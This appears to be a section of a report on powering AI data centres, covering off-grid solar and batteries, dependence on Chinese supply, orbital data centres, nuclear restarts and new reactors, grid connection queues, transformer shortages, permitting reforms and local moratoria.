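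He predicted that most new data centres breaking ground by 2027 would run mainly on solar, though he admitted that every forecaster he respects disagreed. According to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*, the IEA, one of those who disagree, expects solar generation for American data centres to grow from about 20 TWh in 2025 to just under 100 TWh in 2035, an average of 11 GW that year. It expects gas to supply far more throughout the period.

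Reliability is the weakest part of his plan. Ember thinks that supplying every hour of the year would take so many panels and batteries that it is probably uneconomical. At the Texan prices above, Handmer's design costs $5.9 billion more than Ember's. The sites differ, so the comparison is rough, but the extra spending gains little, because running at 97% loses only about eleven days of computing a year. If idle Nvidia equipment loses almost $600 million of value a month, those days cost around $210 million a year, or $1 billion over five years. The additional panels only make sense if the computing is worth several times what the chips cost.

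Tolerating some downtime is cheaper. Handmer points out that chips can use much less power with a small loss of computing, and that weather forecasts give a few days' warning. An operator who cut power by 5% as soon as the forecast turned bad could avoid cutting it by 50% three days later. This suits AI training, which can slow down and catch up later, better than a service whose customers expect immediate answers.

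A gas or diesel backup makes an even bigger difference to the number of panels needed. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel cites a calculation by the blogger Austin Vernon that generators supplying 10% of the energy in winter reduce the number of panels by 60%. That would cut the panels in Handmer's design from 10 GW to 4 GW. North American Clean Energy estimates that a system running on 90% solar costs $23 per megawatt-hour more than gas alone, while one with 44% solar costs about the same as gas. For a 1 GW data centre, the $23 premium is $200 million a year, and finishing one month earlier would pay for almost three years of that premium.

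Solar panels and batteries save a lot of fuel but barely reduce the number of backup generators a data centre needs. Once a long cloudy spell has drained the batteries, the generators have to power nearly the whole data centre, so a 1 GW site still needs close to 1 GW of them unless it can reduce its power use. The generators can be cheap, inefficient engines because they seldom run. Data centres usually buy diesel generators for emergencies anyway, though air-pollution permits tend to limit the hours they can run.

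Another option is to store solar energy from the summer for use in winter. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) models a 1 GW site that uses surplus power to make hydrogen and stores it in underground salt caverns. This design would save $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone, but it could only be used in places with suitable salt deposits.

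Solar power without a backup would cost far more in much of the United States than in the desert. *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers* finds that supplying direct current from panels and batteries, without converting it to alternating current on the way, saves an average of 17%, or $70 per megawatt-hour, across the continental states. This implies a cost of about $340 per megawatt-hour even after the saving. As of mid-2025, nobody had built an off-grid solar system of this kind at large scale, according to *North American Clean Energy*.

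### Batteries run short before panels

Ember's ratio is 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of storage for each gigawatt of off-grid data centres. At that ratio, the panels installed worldwide in 2025 could have supported about 110 GW of data centres, but the storage only 18 GW. Colthorpe (2026) reports in *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year 'growth surge' in 2026* that the world added 307 GWh of storage in 2025 and that BloombergNEF forecasts additions of 535 GWh in 2026 and 638 GWh in 2027. The batteries forecast for 2026 could support 31 GW, about as much as AI would add if its power capacity doubled in a year from 30 GW.

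So far, data centres are buying batteries to smooth out sudden swings in demand and cover short interruptions. BloombergNEF expects American data centres to add 4.9 GW of on-site storage in 2026, with a capacity of 7.4 GWh. At full output, those batteries would last an hour and a half.

Battery makers do expand quickly, though. Shipments of storage cells almost doubled in 2025, to 612 GWh, according to ESS News' *InfoLink* (2026), so for one year at least they kept pace with AI. Demand grew faster, and within about six months the market went from glut to shortage. In April 2026 some leading Chinese manufacturers had orders until the end of March 2027 (SMM's *China Faces Battery Cell Shortage, Energy Storage Sector Expands Capacity*, 2026). Their buyers would wait about a year, compared with three to five years for a large gas turbine. Manufacturers can also convert car battery lines to storage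 cells, as Ford decided in December 2025 to do at a Kentucky plant.

Supply pressure has shifted to materials. Most storage batteries use lithium iron phosphate in one electrode, and CRU's *How rising costs and demand are reshaping the battery value chain* estimates that the plants making it are running at nearly 90% of capacity in 2026, with output up by more than half. Lithium prices swing widely. S&P Global recorded a fall from $78,200 a tonne in November 2022 to about $8,000 in mid-2025, and then the storage boom drove the price up again. It has since dropped from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to around 80,000, according to an executive at the Chinese manufacturer Envision quoted in Lu (2026), *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%*. He thinks this will cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15%. A mine usually takes years to open, so another surge in demand could bring high prices back before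 new supply arrives.

### Dependence on China

Chinese companies account for more than 80% of production at every main stage of solar manufacturing. They also make most of the world's storage batteries. Trade barriers make batteries much more expensive for American buyers. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) gives average battery pack prices of $145 per kilowatt-hour in North America and $88 in China. A Tesla Megapack, which includes the power electronics and cooling, costs about $278 per kilowatt-hour.

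An AI company could afford the more expensive batteries. For 17 GWh, the difference between the two pack prices is about $1 billion, or 2% of the cost of a 1 GW data centre. Handmer makes the same point about panels, which he prices at 8 cents per watt before tariffs. A 200% tariff would add $1.6 billion to the cost of his 10 GW array.

Losing access to the equipment would be far more serious. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Handmer that China could restrict exports of panels and batteries, much as the United States restricts exports of AI chips. In October 2025 China announced controls on some advanced lithium batteries and battery materials, then suspended them the following month. In January 2027 it will also end a tax rebate on battery exports, which will raise prices abroad.

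American factories can assemble more than 50 GW of solar panels a year but import most of the cells. Handmer thinks the United States could build the whole supply chain, from raw silicon to finished panel, in two years or less if someone funded it today. Patel objected that many of Handmer's forecasts assume a wartime level of effort. Elon Musk gave a slower timetable in January 2026, when he said that Tesla and SpaceX were each working towards making 100 GW of solar equipment a year in the United States and that this would take about three years.

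### Data centres in orbit

Musk also wants to put solar-powered data centres in space. A satellite that follows the boundary between day and night is almost always in sunlight, so it needs very little storage. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data centre satellites. Google plans to test its AI chips on two prototypes by early 2027. Musk assumes 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite, so 1 GW of satellites would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Launching them would take 100 flights of SpaceX's Starship at its planned load of 100 tonnes. The 100 GW a year that Musk proposes would take 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day, whereas the world made a little over 300 orbital launches in 2025. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching 1 GW would cost $15 billion, about as much as Handmer's solar farm at Texan prices. At $200 per kilogram,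 which Google's researchers think is possible by the mid-2030s, it would cost $2 billion.

Cooling is the most obvious engineering problem, because a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and can only radiate it. A radiator at 57°C sheds roughly 1.2 kilowatts per square metre from its two sides, so 1 GW of chips needs more than 800,000 square metres of radiator, as well as about 3 square kilometres of solar panels. Musk's figure allows 10 kilograms per kilowatt for all of this plus the chips, wiring and frame. Radiation also damages electronics and corrupts data, and there is no technician on site to replace a failed chip. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which is much harder between satellites flying in formation than through cables in one building.

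## Nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which produces steam to drive a turbine. Unlike a solar farm, it runs through nights and cloudy weeks without batteries. American reactors average more than 90% of their maximum output, so 1 GW of reactors generates as much electricity in a year as 4 or 5 GW of American solar farms. But reactors take far longer to build. The last two that American companies finished, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took ten years from first concrete to first electricity.

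A technology company that wants more nuclear power can pay to restart a closed reactor, or it can back a new large reactor or several small ones with factory-made parts. Restarts in the United States could add 2.25 GW by early 2029. New reactors of any size are unlikely to add that much there before the early 2030s.

### Restarting closed reactors

An owner restarting a reactor already has the building, the reactor vessel and the turbine. It still has to repair the equipment, retrain operators, buy fuel and get the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US safety regulator, to restore its permission to operate. Three American owners are now trying to restart reactors that were being decommissioned. According to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026), no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after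 its owner began decommissioning it.

| Reactor | Capacity (MW) | Closed | Progress by the end of November 2026 | Expected restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 | May 2022 | Fuel loaded, chain reaction not started | End of 2026 |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | 835 | September 2019 | Environmental review finished | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 | August 2020 | Federal loan agreed | Early 2029 |

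At Palisades, crews began loading fuel at the end of August and stopped in September when a fuel assembly tilted. Engineers took two weeks to design, build and deliver a special machine to retrieve it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in late October that he hoped the reactor would restart by the end of November (Arney, *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*, 2026). On 30 November it was still in cold shutdown (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). Operators had yet to test the control and safety systems, heat the cooling water, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

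Three Mile Island Unit 1 stands beside the reactor that partly melted down in 1979. Regulators said in July that it was on track to restart by mid-2027, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026). Its owner, Constellation, more cautiously aims to restart it before the end of 2027.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the owners are not spending enough on safety. He pointed out that engineers designed most American plants for the natural disasters of the 1970s and 1980s, and that climate change is making extreme weather worse.

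Few other closed American reactors are intact enough to restart. Owners can also increase the output of operating reactors by fitting better turbines and pumps. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Commitment* (2026) reports 4.7 GW of planned additions under a programme covering both upgrades and restarts, which has a goal of 5 GW by 2029. If AI's power capacity doubled from 30 GW in a single year, it would need another 30 GW, six times that goal.

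### What technology companies have bought

Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of Three Mile Island Unit 1 for 20 years. Google signed a 25-year contract for most of Duane Arnold's output in 2025. Other large contracts are for reactors that are already running. Amazon is buying up to 1.9 GW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, and Meta will buy 1.1 GW from the Clinton plant in Illinois starting in 2027. Such a contract can save a plant from closing, but if the plant would have kept running anyway, its other customers have to find replacement power.

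Contracts for new reactors cover more capacity and have later target dates. Amazon and the reactor developer X-energy aim to build 5 GW by 2039. Google has an agreement with Kairos Power for 500 MW by 2035, and in January 2026 Meta announced deals with TerraPower and Oklo that could add about 4 GW by 2035. No new reactor from these agreements is on the grid yet.

Microsoft and Google have agreed to buy electricity from fusion plants. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms and has never supplied a grid. Helion began building a plant in Washington state in 2025 and has promised Microsoft at least 50 MW from 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a 400 MW plant in Virginia for the early 2030s and has sold half of its output to Google. Even if both plants succeed on time, together they will supply less than 500 MW.

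### From design to first power

| Step | Typical time | Can it overlap with other steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed design | Several years for a new design, much less for a repeat | Yes, but late changes force crews to redo work |
| Licence | 14–18 months for recent US construction permits, four years for Vogtle | Yes, with design and early orders |
| Heavy forgings | About three years for a finished reactor vessel | Yes, if the buyer orders early |
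| First fuel | One to two years for ordinary fuel | Yes |
| Construction | Five to ten years | Only partly |
| Commissioning | Six to twelve months | Hardly |

A large reactor vessel holds water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. Forges press each of its rings from a single steel ingot, which can weigh hundreds of tonnes, because fewer welds mean fewer places to crack. Only a handful of forges, mostly in Asia and Europe, can make the largest parts. As with turbine blades, manufacturers would have to build new factories before they could fill many more orders.

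The steps in commissioning a reactor have to happen in order. Operators load fuel, start the chain reaction at very low power and then raise the output in stages, testing the plant at each one. Vogtle's first new reactor received its fuel in October 2022 and entered commercial service nine months later.

### The same reactors in different countries

The table gives the time from first concrete to the first electricity sent to the grid. It leaves out design and licensing.

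| Reactor | Capacity (GW) | Started | Connected | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamanville 3, France | 1.6 | 2007 | 2024 | 17 |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 1.6 | 2005 | 2022 | 17 |
| Vogtle 3, United States | 1.1 | 2013 | 2023 | 10 |
| Shin Hanul 1, South Korea | 1.3 | 2012 | 2022 | 10 |
| Sanmen 1, China | 1.2 | 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
| Taishan 1, China | 1.7 | 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
| Tricastin 1, France | 0.9 | 1974 | 1980 | 6 |
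| Zhangzhou 1, China | 1.1 | 2019 | 2024 | 5 |
| Hanul 5, South Korea | 1.0 | 1999 | 2003 | 4 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan | 1.3 | 1992 | 1996 | 3 |

Among large countries, France built fastest relative to its population. In March 1974, after oil prices had quadrupled, its government decided to get most of the country's electricity from reactors. The state power company ordered them in batches of nearly identical units from one manufacturer. From 1980 to 1990 France connected 45 of these reactors, with a total capacity of about 47 GW. It connected eight in 1981 alone. Scaled up to today's American population, the average pace would be about 27 GW a year, close to what AI would need in that first year of doubling. But the first units of the 1974 programme took six years to come online, and construction slowed as France moved to larger and newer designs. The last four reactors of that era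 each took 9–13 years to build.

China's nuclear capacity grew from 20 GW to 61 GW in the ten years to 2024, or about 4 GW a year. France added capacity at a similar rate in the 1980s with one twenty-fifth as many people. Since 2022 the Chinese government has approved about ten reactors a year, which should roughly double or triple annual additions around 2030.

### How much of the delay is avoidable

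Builders constructed and tested Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, a 1.3 GW reactor, in just over three years with 1990s equipment, so building a reactor does not physically require ten years. Nobody knows how much faster an automated builder could work.

Much of the difference comes from unfamiliar designs and lack of practice. Sanmen 1 in China and Vogtle 3 in the United States use the same American design, the AP1000, and took almost equally long, even though China had built reactors much more recently. Sanmen 1 was the first AP1000, and faults in its new type of coolant pump delayed it. Flamanville 3 in France took almost twice as long as Taishan 1 in China, although they also share a design. France had not started building a reactor in the previous 16 years, and contractors had to redo defective welds.

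If the five years Zhangzhou took are normal for a practised industry, about half of the ten years Vogtle took were avoidable. An industry can also slow down while it keeps building, as South Korea's did after investigators found forged safety certificates for reactor parts in 2012 and 2013 and later governments reversed nuclear policy.

Delays caused by rules are hard to separate from those caused by poor work. When an inspector rejects a weld, a stricter standard and a careless welder can both be responsible. Some delays do come mainly from rules. In 2009, for example, the NRC began requiring new designs to withstand the impact of an airliner, so Westinghouse had to redesign the AP1000's outer building.

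Financing mostly affects whether a project starts. If a builder borrows at 7% and spends evenly during construction, interest adds about 19% to the cost of a five-year project and 43% to that of a ten-year project. Vogtle's two reactors cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. The owners of two similar reactors in South Carolina had spent about $9 billion when they abandoned the project in 2017.

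The US government now wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030. *Energy secretary says $17.5B in loans will help* (Revell, 2026) reports $17.5 billion in conditional loans for the supply chain. If construction of all ten starts in 2030, they will add about 11 GW around 2035 at Zhangzhou's construction speed, or around 2040 at Vogtle's.

### Licences without construction dates

In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The regulator has met that deadline for the construction permits of several small modular reactors, which produce up to about 300 MW each and use factory-made parts. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that the NRC reviewed a 300 MW reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee in 14 months. In November the NRC approved Long Mott, a Texas plant with four 80 MW reactors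 from X-energy, on an 18-month schedule. The review period starts when the NRC accepts an application, which can be some weeks after the company submits it.

These permits allow construction, but the owners need a separate licence before they can load fuel, so the new deadlines have not yet produced a working commercial reactor. AI could help to draft the applications, but neither owner has committed to building. The Tennessee Valley Authority has set no construction date for Clinch River and is still negotiating who would pay for cost overruns. The chemical company Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision on Long Mott in 2027 and to start the plant early in the next decade, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

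TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, is excavating the site for a 345 MW reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. Its lead contractor, Bechtel, left in September 2026 after the companies failed to agree on terms for the next phase. TerraPower still plans to start supplying power in 2031, according to Bleizeffer (2026) in *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*. Even a small reactor with factory-made parts needs a large crew on site, and Bechtel's departure disrupted plans to house as many as 1,600 construction workers, as Meadows (2026) reports in *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo*.

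### Fuel for small reactors

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Enrichment plants raise this to 3–5% for ordinary reactors. Many small designs, including TerraPower's and X-energy's, need fuel enriched to between 5% and 20%, known as HALEU (high-assay low-enriched uranium). HALEU lets a small core run longer or produce more heat, but the West has very little capacity to make it. In 2022 TerraPower postponed its reactor by at least two years because the only commercial supplier was Russian.

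One of X-energy's reactors produces 200 MW of heat, or 73 gigawatt-days in a year at full output. X-energy expects to get about 165 gigawatt-days from each tonne of uranium, so the reactor needs about 0.44 tonnes a year. The American company Centrus has a demonstration line that can make about 0.9 tonnes a year. Its entire output would fuel two of Long Mott's four reactors, enough to generate 160 MW of electricity.

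Enriching uranium to 5% takes about four fifths of the work needed to reach the 15.5% that X-energy uses, so the further enrichment is not a serious technical obstacle. Companies hesitate to build enrichment plants without firm orders, and reactor buyers hesitate to order without a fuel supply. In January 2026 the US government awarded $2.7 billion to three companies to expand enrichment, including $1.8 billion for HALEU, but the new plants will take years to build. Developers can avoid the shortage by choosing a design that uses ordinary fuel, such as the one for Clinch River.

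A very fast expansion would also strain uranium mining. Reactors use about 170 tonnes of natural uranium a year per gigawatt, and a new mine often takes ten years or more to open.

### Could factories copy reactors quickly?

Small reactors could in time spread much faster than large ones, because workers and machines improve with repetition and a finished factory can keep making the same product. The best recent evidence comes from Aalo Atomics, a Texan start-up that went from breaking ground to a self-sustaining chain reaction in less than eight months, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). Aalo was one of four American developers to start a chain reaction in a very small reactor by 4 July 2026. It is moving into a factory of a million square feet and plans to power a data centre with a 10 MW reactor in 2027.

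Aalo's first reactor ran at essentially zero power and produced no useful heat or electricity, so the company has not yet shown that it can build a working power plant in that time. A 1 GW data centre would need a hundred of the 10 MW reactors. Adding 30 GW a year would take 3,000 reactors a year, or about eight a day.

Small reactors have not always been quick to build so far. China's HTR-PM, a 210 MW plant with the same general type of reactor as X-energy's, took nine years from first concrete to grid connection. Small reactors also tend to cost more per watt. Ontario expects to pay C$20.9 billion, or roughly US$12–13 billion per gigawatt, for four 300 MW reactors at Darlington of the same design as Clinch River's. An AI company might accept that price, since it is lower than the cost of Handmer's solar design in Texas, but the first Darlington unit is not due until about 2030.

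Long construction times matter more as growth gets faster. If nuclear capacity doubles every *D* years and each plant takes *L* years to build, the capacity under construction has to equal 2^(*L*/*D*) − 1 times the capacity already running. With yearly doubling and five-year construction, the multiple is 31. Those unfinished plants would tie up steel, workers and money without powering any AI. With the same doubling time, the multiple would be 1,023 for ten-year construction and 0.6 for eight-month construction.

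Large reactors are more practical if growth is slower. If capacity doubles every five years and reactors take five years to build, builders need only as much capacity under construction as is already running. France exceeded that in 1980, when it was building about twice as much reactor capacity as it had in operation.

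## Permits, grid connections and transformers

A company that has bought its turbines, panels or reactor still needs permission to build and, in most cases, a connection to the grid. In the United States, the connection often takes longer than the construction. The median time from connection request to operation rose from less than 20 months for power plants that started operating in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which tracks connection queues, reports a median of more than four years for plants completed between 2018 and 2024.

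Governments could shorten part of this wait by changing the rules, and AI companies have a strong financial reason to press them to do so. The rest of the wait is for power lines to be built and transformers to arrive, which new laws would do little to speed up.

### From empty land to a live connection

A developer usually secures a site, then asks the city or county to rezone it or grant a special permit. Officials hold public hearings, and neighbours can challenge the decision in court. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for Digital Gateway, a planned complex of up to 37 data centres in Prince William County, because the county had not advertised the hearing properly. County supervisors had approved the project 20 months earlier.

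A gas plant, or a data centre with its own generators, also needs an air-pollution permit. For a large source, the developer has to model how the exhaust will spread and show that the source will use the best available pollution controls. Preparing the application takes months, and the Clean Air Act gives the permitting agency a year to decide after it receives a complete one. Smaller sources qualify for simpler permits.

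Federal environmental review applies only to projects that need federal land, money or permits, so many data centres on private land avoid it. Long power lines and solar farms in western deserts often have to go through it. A full environmental impact statement typically takes around two years.

Meanwhile, the developer asks the grid operator or local utility for a connection. Engineers add the project to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines and transformers that would overload. They estimate the cost of any upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. A second study works out the physical connection and its cost. If the developer accepts that cost, the parties sign an interconnection agreement and the utility starts work. Works in Progress puts the median time from request to agreement at 34 months for agreements signed in 2023, which suggests that well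 over half of the wait passes before construction starts.

Data centres go through a similar but separate process, usually with the local utility. PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves an area from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. It has no queue for large users and relies on utilities to forecast new demand (PJM, 2026).

Developers pay for the equipment that serves only their site, and often for part of the wider upgrades. Utilities increasingly want long-term commitments from data centres, because without them other customers would pay for lines left idle by cancelled projects. In July 2025 Ohio regulators decided that new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, whether or not they use it, for up to twelve years. Requests to AEP Ohio then fell from 30 GW to 13 GW.

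Generating power on site avoids most of the grid process, but the developer still needs land, an air permit and usually transformers.

### How one withdrawal delays other projects

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, apply in that order to connect power plants to the same line. The line can carry the output of A's plant only after a $60 million upgrade, which A agrees to pay for. The upgrade leaves enough room for B's plant, so B's study shows no cost. If A then withdraws, nobody builds the upgrade, and engineers have to study B's plant again without it, which leaves B facing the $60 million bill. If B can't afford it and withdraws too, the engineers have to study C's plant again.

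Developers have withdrawn 72% of the grid connection requests they have made since 2000. If each of three earlier projects has a 72% chance of withdrawing, independently of the others, the chance that all three stay is about 2%. In one extreme case, a new study raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million when it was already running.

Many requests for grid connections were not serious. Applying was cheap, so some developers applied at several sites to find the one with the lowest upgrade costs. In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were seeking connections to the main Texas grid, whose record demand is 85.9 GW.

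Grid operators now study projects in clusters and divide the cost of shared upgrades among them, so one withdrawal changes the results less. They have also raised deposits and now ask for proof that the developer controls its site. Works in Progress proposes going further by auctioning places in a faster study. Developers know better than the grid operator how likely their projects are to succeed, and those with the best projects would pay the most to go first.

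Quicker studies would still leave the upgrades to build. In a survey of power developers, transmission construction was the leading cause of project delays.

### Transformers and switchgear

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity. Power plants use transformers to raise the voltage for long-distance transmission, because lines lose less energy at higher voltages. Data centres use them to lower it again. Switchgear is the set of switches and circuit breakers that connects circuits and disconnects them when there is a fault.

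In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American lead time at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for transformers that connect power plants to the grid. High-voltage circuit breakers took almost three years to arrive at the end of 2023. The lower-voltage switchgear used at a data centre usually takes closer to a year.

Manufacturers design most large transformers for a particular site. The core is made of thousands of thin sheets of a steel whose aligned crystals reduce energy losses, and only one company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes this steel in the United States. Workers wind insulated copper around the core, much of it by hand. They dry the assembly in a vacuum oven, since moisture ruins the insulation, then fill the tank with oil and test the transformer at voltages well above normal. If the transformer fails, they may have to take it apart and rebuild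 the windings. New winders need long training before they can work on the largest units.

Utilities are replacing transformers from the 1960s and 1970s, every new solar farm needs its own, and data centres are ordering them too. Wood Mackenzie expected the American supply of power transformers to fall 30% short of demand in 2025, even with imports making up about 80% of that supply. Prices had risen 77% since 2019.

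Manufacturers are building more factories, but these also take years. Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. Siemens Energy plans to start making large transformers in Charlotte, North Carolina, in 2027, but Cleveland-Cliffs dropped a planned transformer factory in West Virginia in 2025. Like turbine makers, transformer makers risk demand falling before a new factory has paid for itself.

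The price of transformers is not much of an obstacle for AI companies. A 1 GW data centre might need five large transformers at up to $10 million each, which together would be about a thousandth of the cost of the site. An AI company can easily outbid a utility for a manufacturing slot, but the utility then has to wait longer for its own transformers. This could delay the data centre if the same utility is building its power line.

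### Cutting demand at peak hours

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of its capacity is unused the rest of the time. A data centre that promises to draw less power in those hours could connect before the utility finishes grid upgrades, or without some of them. To cut its draw, the data centre could slow its computing, move work to another site, or run on batteries or generators until the peak passes.

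In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand the existing grid could serve if that demand were cut at peak times. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions that together account for 95% of the American peak. They added a constant new load in each region and cut it whenever total demand would have exceeded the region's past seasonal peak. The grid can fit more new users if they are willing to give up more energy over a year.

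| Energy the new users give up | Room on the grid (GW) | Hours a year with some reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 |

Most of the reductions would be partial. In the first case, the new users would keep at least half of their power in almost 90% of the hours when their supply was reduced, and they would lose energy equal to 22 hours of full operation a year. If AI's worldwide power demand doubled every year, it would grow by 90 GW in the first two years. The American grid could in principle take that much if the new users gave up 0.5% of their yearly energy, but it could not also take the third year's growth.

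The estimate covers total supply in each region and leaves out the limits of individual power lines. A region can have plenty of spare generation while the only line to a proposed data centre is full. Owners also shut power plants for maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is low, and a large constant load would leave less time for this. Electric cars and new factories would use some of the same spare capacity. The 76 GW is therefore closer to an upper limit than to the data centre load that utilities could connect next year.

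Data centres also have to reduce their demand in an orderly way. On 22 July 2026, data centres drawing almost 3.9 GW in PJM's area switched to their own generators at once after a routine grid disturbance. Operators managed it safely, but suddenly losing that much demand disturbs voltage and frequency across a very wide area. PJM has proposed rules that would require data centres to stay connected through routine grid disturbances.

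Power plants can connect on similar terms. The Texas grid operator lets them start before the upgrades are complete if they accept that it may reduce their output when lines are full. According to Works in Progress, this is a large part of why its queue moves fastest. Other grids offer the option too, but developers choose the slower, guaranteed connection for 87% of the capacity they apply for. Outside Texas, plants without a guaranteed connection lose the payments that grid operators make for being available when demand is high.

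### New rules since 2025

In October 2025 the US Department of Energy told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, to write rules for connecting large users promptly. That December, FERC ordered PJM to create new services for data centres that share a site with a power plant. One of them lets the data centre connect while upgrades are under way, provided PJM can interrupt its supply, as the law firm Foley explains in *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

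On 18 June 2026 FERC gave the six regional grid operators it regulates 60 days to defend their rules for large electricity users or propose better ones. The orders did not change any rules themselves, according to *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, by the law firm Foley. FERC also wants large users to guarantee a minimum payment towards the cost of the grid, backed by financial security, according to White & Case, another law firm.

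PJM had proposed cutting off large users during shortages if they had not brought new power plants with them. FERC rejected most of this plan on 9 October because it intruded on states' powers and might be discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*.

PJM filed a new proposal on 16 November to study power plants and large users together and finish in one year instead of two. It has asked for a decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. Some customers dislike this plan too. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues on behalf of large corporate electricity buyers that it would slow connections. The government wanted faster connections and the industry was willing to pay for them, but after more than a year of work the government still had not settled the rules for the country's largest grid. PJM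 already has one fast track, but it considers only ten large power plant requests a year (PJM).

Some states have moved faster. In June 2025 Texas passed a law that requires new data centres of 75 MW or more to disclose duplicate grid connection requests, pay for their connection studies and accept supply cuts during emergencies.

Environmental law has also loosened. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to federal agencies on how much an environmental review must cover, which makes it harder to stop a project by suing over the review. A presidential order in July 2025 opened federal land to large data centres and sought to exempt more of them from lengthy reviews. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency said that developers could build some non-polluting parts of a site before they had an air permit.

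The Senate approved a bill in November 2026 to speed up reviews of power plants and transmission lines and make data centres pay for their energy costs, according to ABC News (*Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026). Opponents fear it would accelerate the data centre boom and lock in the Trump administration's decisions on federal land (Lavelle, *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight*, 2026). KIRO 7 reports that the bill would also remove some input from tribal nations, and that Senator Maria Cantwell complained it had reached the Senate floor without hearings (*New legislation would allow data centers on public land*, 2026).

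### Local bans

The federal government is trying to speed up building, but towns and counties are increasingly refusing it. On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, passing five full bans and twelve partial ones (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the contests, and several of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 MW. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Residents object to the noise and to how much water, electricity and land data centres use.

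Counts of local moratoria, or temporary bans, depend on what they include. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found 54 in late July, according to S&P Global. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) counts more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions of any kind and values the blocked or delayed projects at $64 billion. The United States has almost 39,000 city, county and township governments, so most of the country remains open, though the bans tend to appear where developers want to build.

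Local opposition also reduces the supply of electricity. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), an open database, listed 148 local moratoria in force in April, including some on solar farms, wind farms and batteries.

New York became the first state with a moratorium in July 2026, when its governor halted new data centres above 50 MW for up to a year. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that more than 12 GW of large projects were seeking connections there. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it ten days later. Higher levels of government can also overrule or discourage local bans. For example, Hood County in Texas dropped a proposed ban after a state senator wrote to the county.

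### What a year is worth

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100 MW data centre over twelve years. In their model, opening a year late costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its total value, while doubling the price of its electricity costs $441 million. They conclude that a company should be willing to pay at least twice the normal American price for power if that lets it open a year sooner.

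The site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. The $550 million loss is far less than a year's revenue because the delay mostly postpones the revenue. This result depends on the price of computing holding up, and the paper presents its exact figures as tentative.

A loss of $550 million on 100 MW is $5,500 per kilowatt, more than twice NextEra's figure for a new combined-cycle gas plant. For a 1 GW data centre, the loss would be $5.5 billion. If the developer offered half of that to a town of 10,000 people in return for a quick approval, the payment would be $275,000 per resident. Community payments are normally far smaller, so the recent votes do not show how towns would respond to such an offer.

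### Could regulation hold back fast growth?

Binder accepts that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could prevent one. He argues that some government would allow a fully automated economy, because it could operate almost anywhere and would make its hosts very rich. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to another. If the United States banned them, China might still allow them, and a ban agreed by both countries would work only if it also bound every other country.

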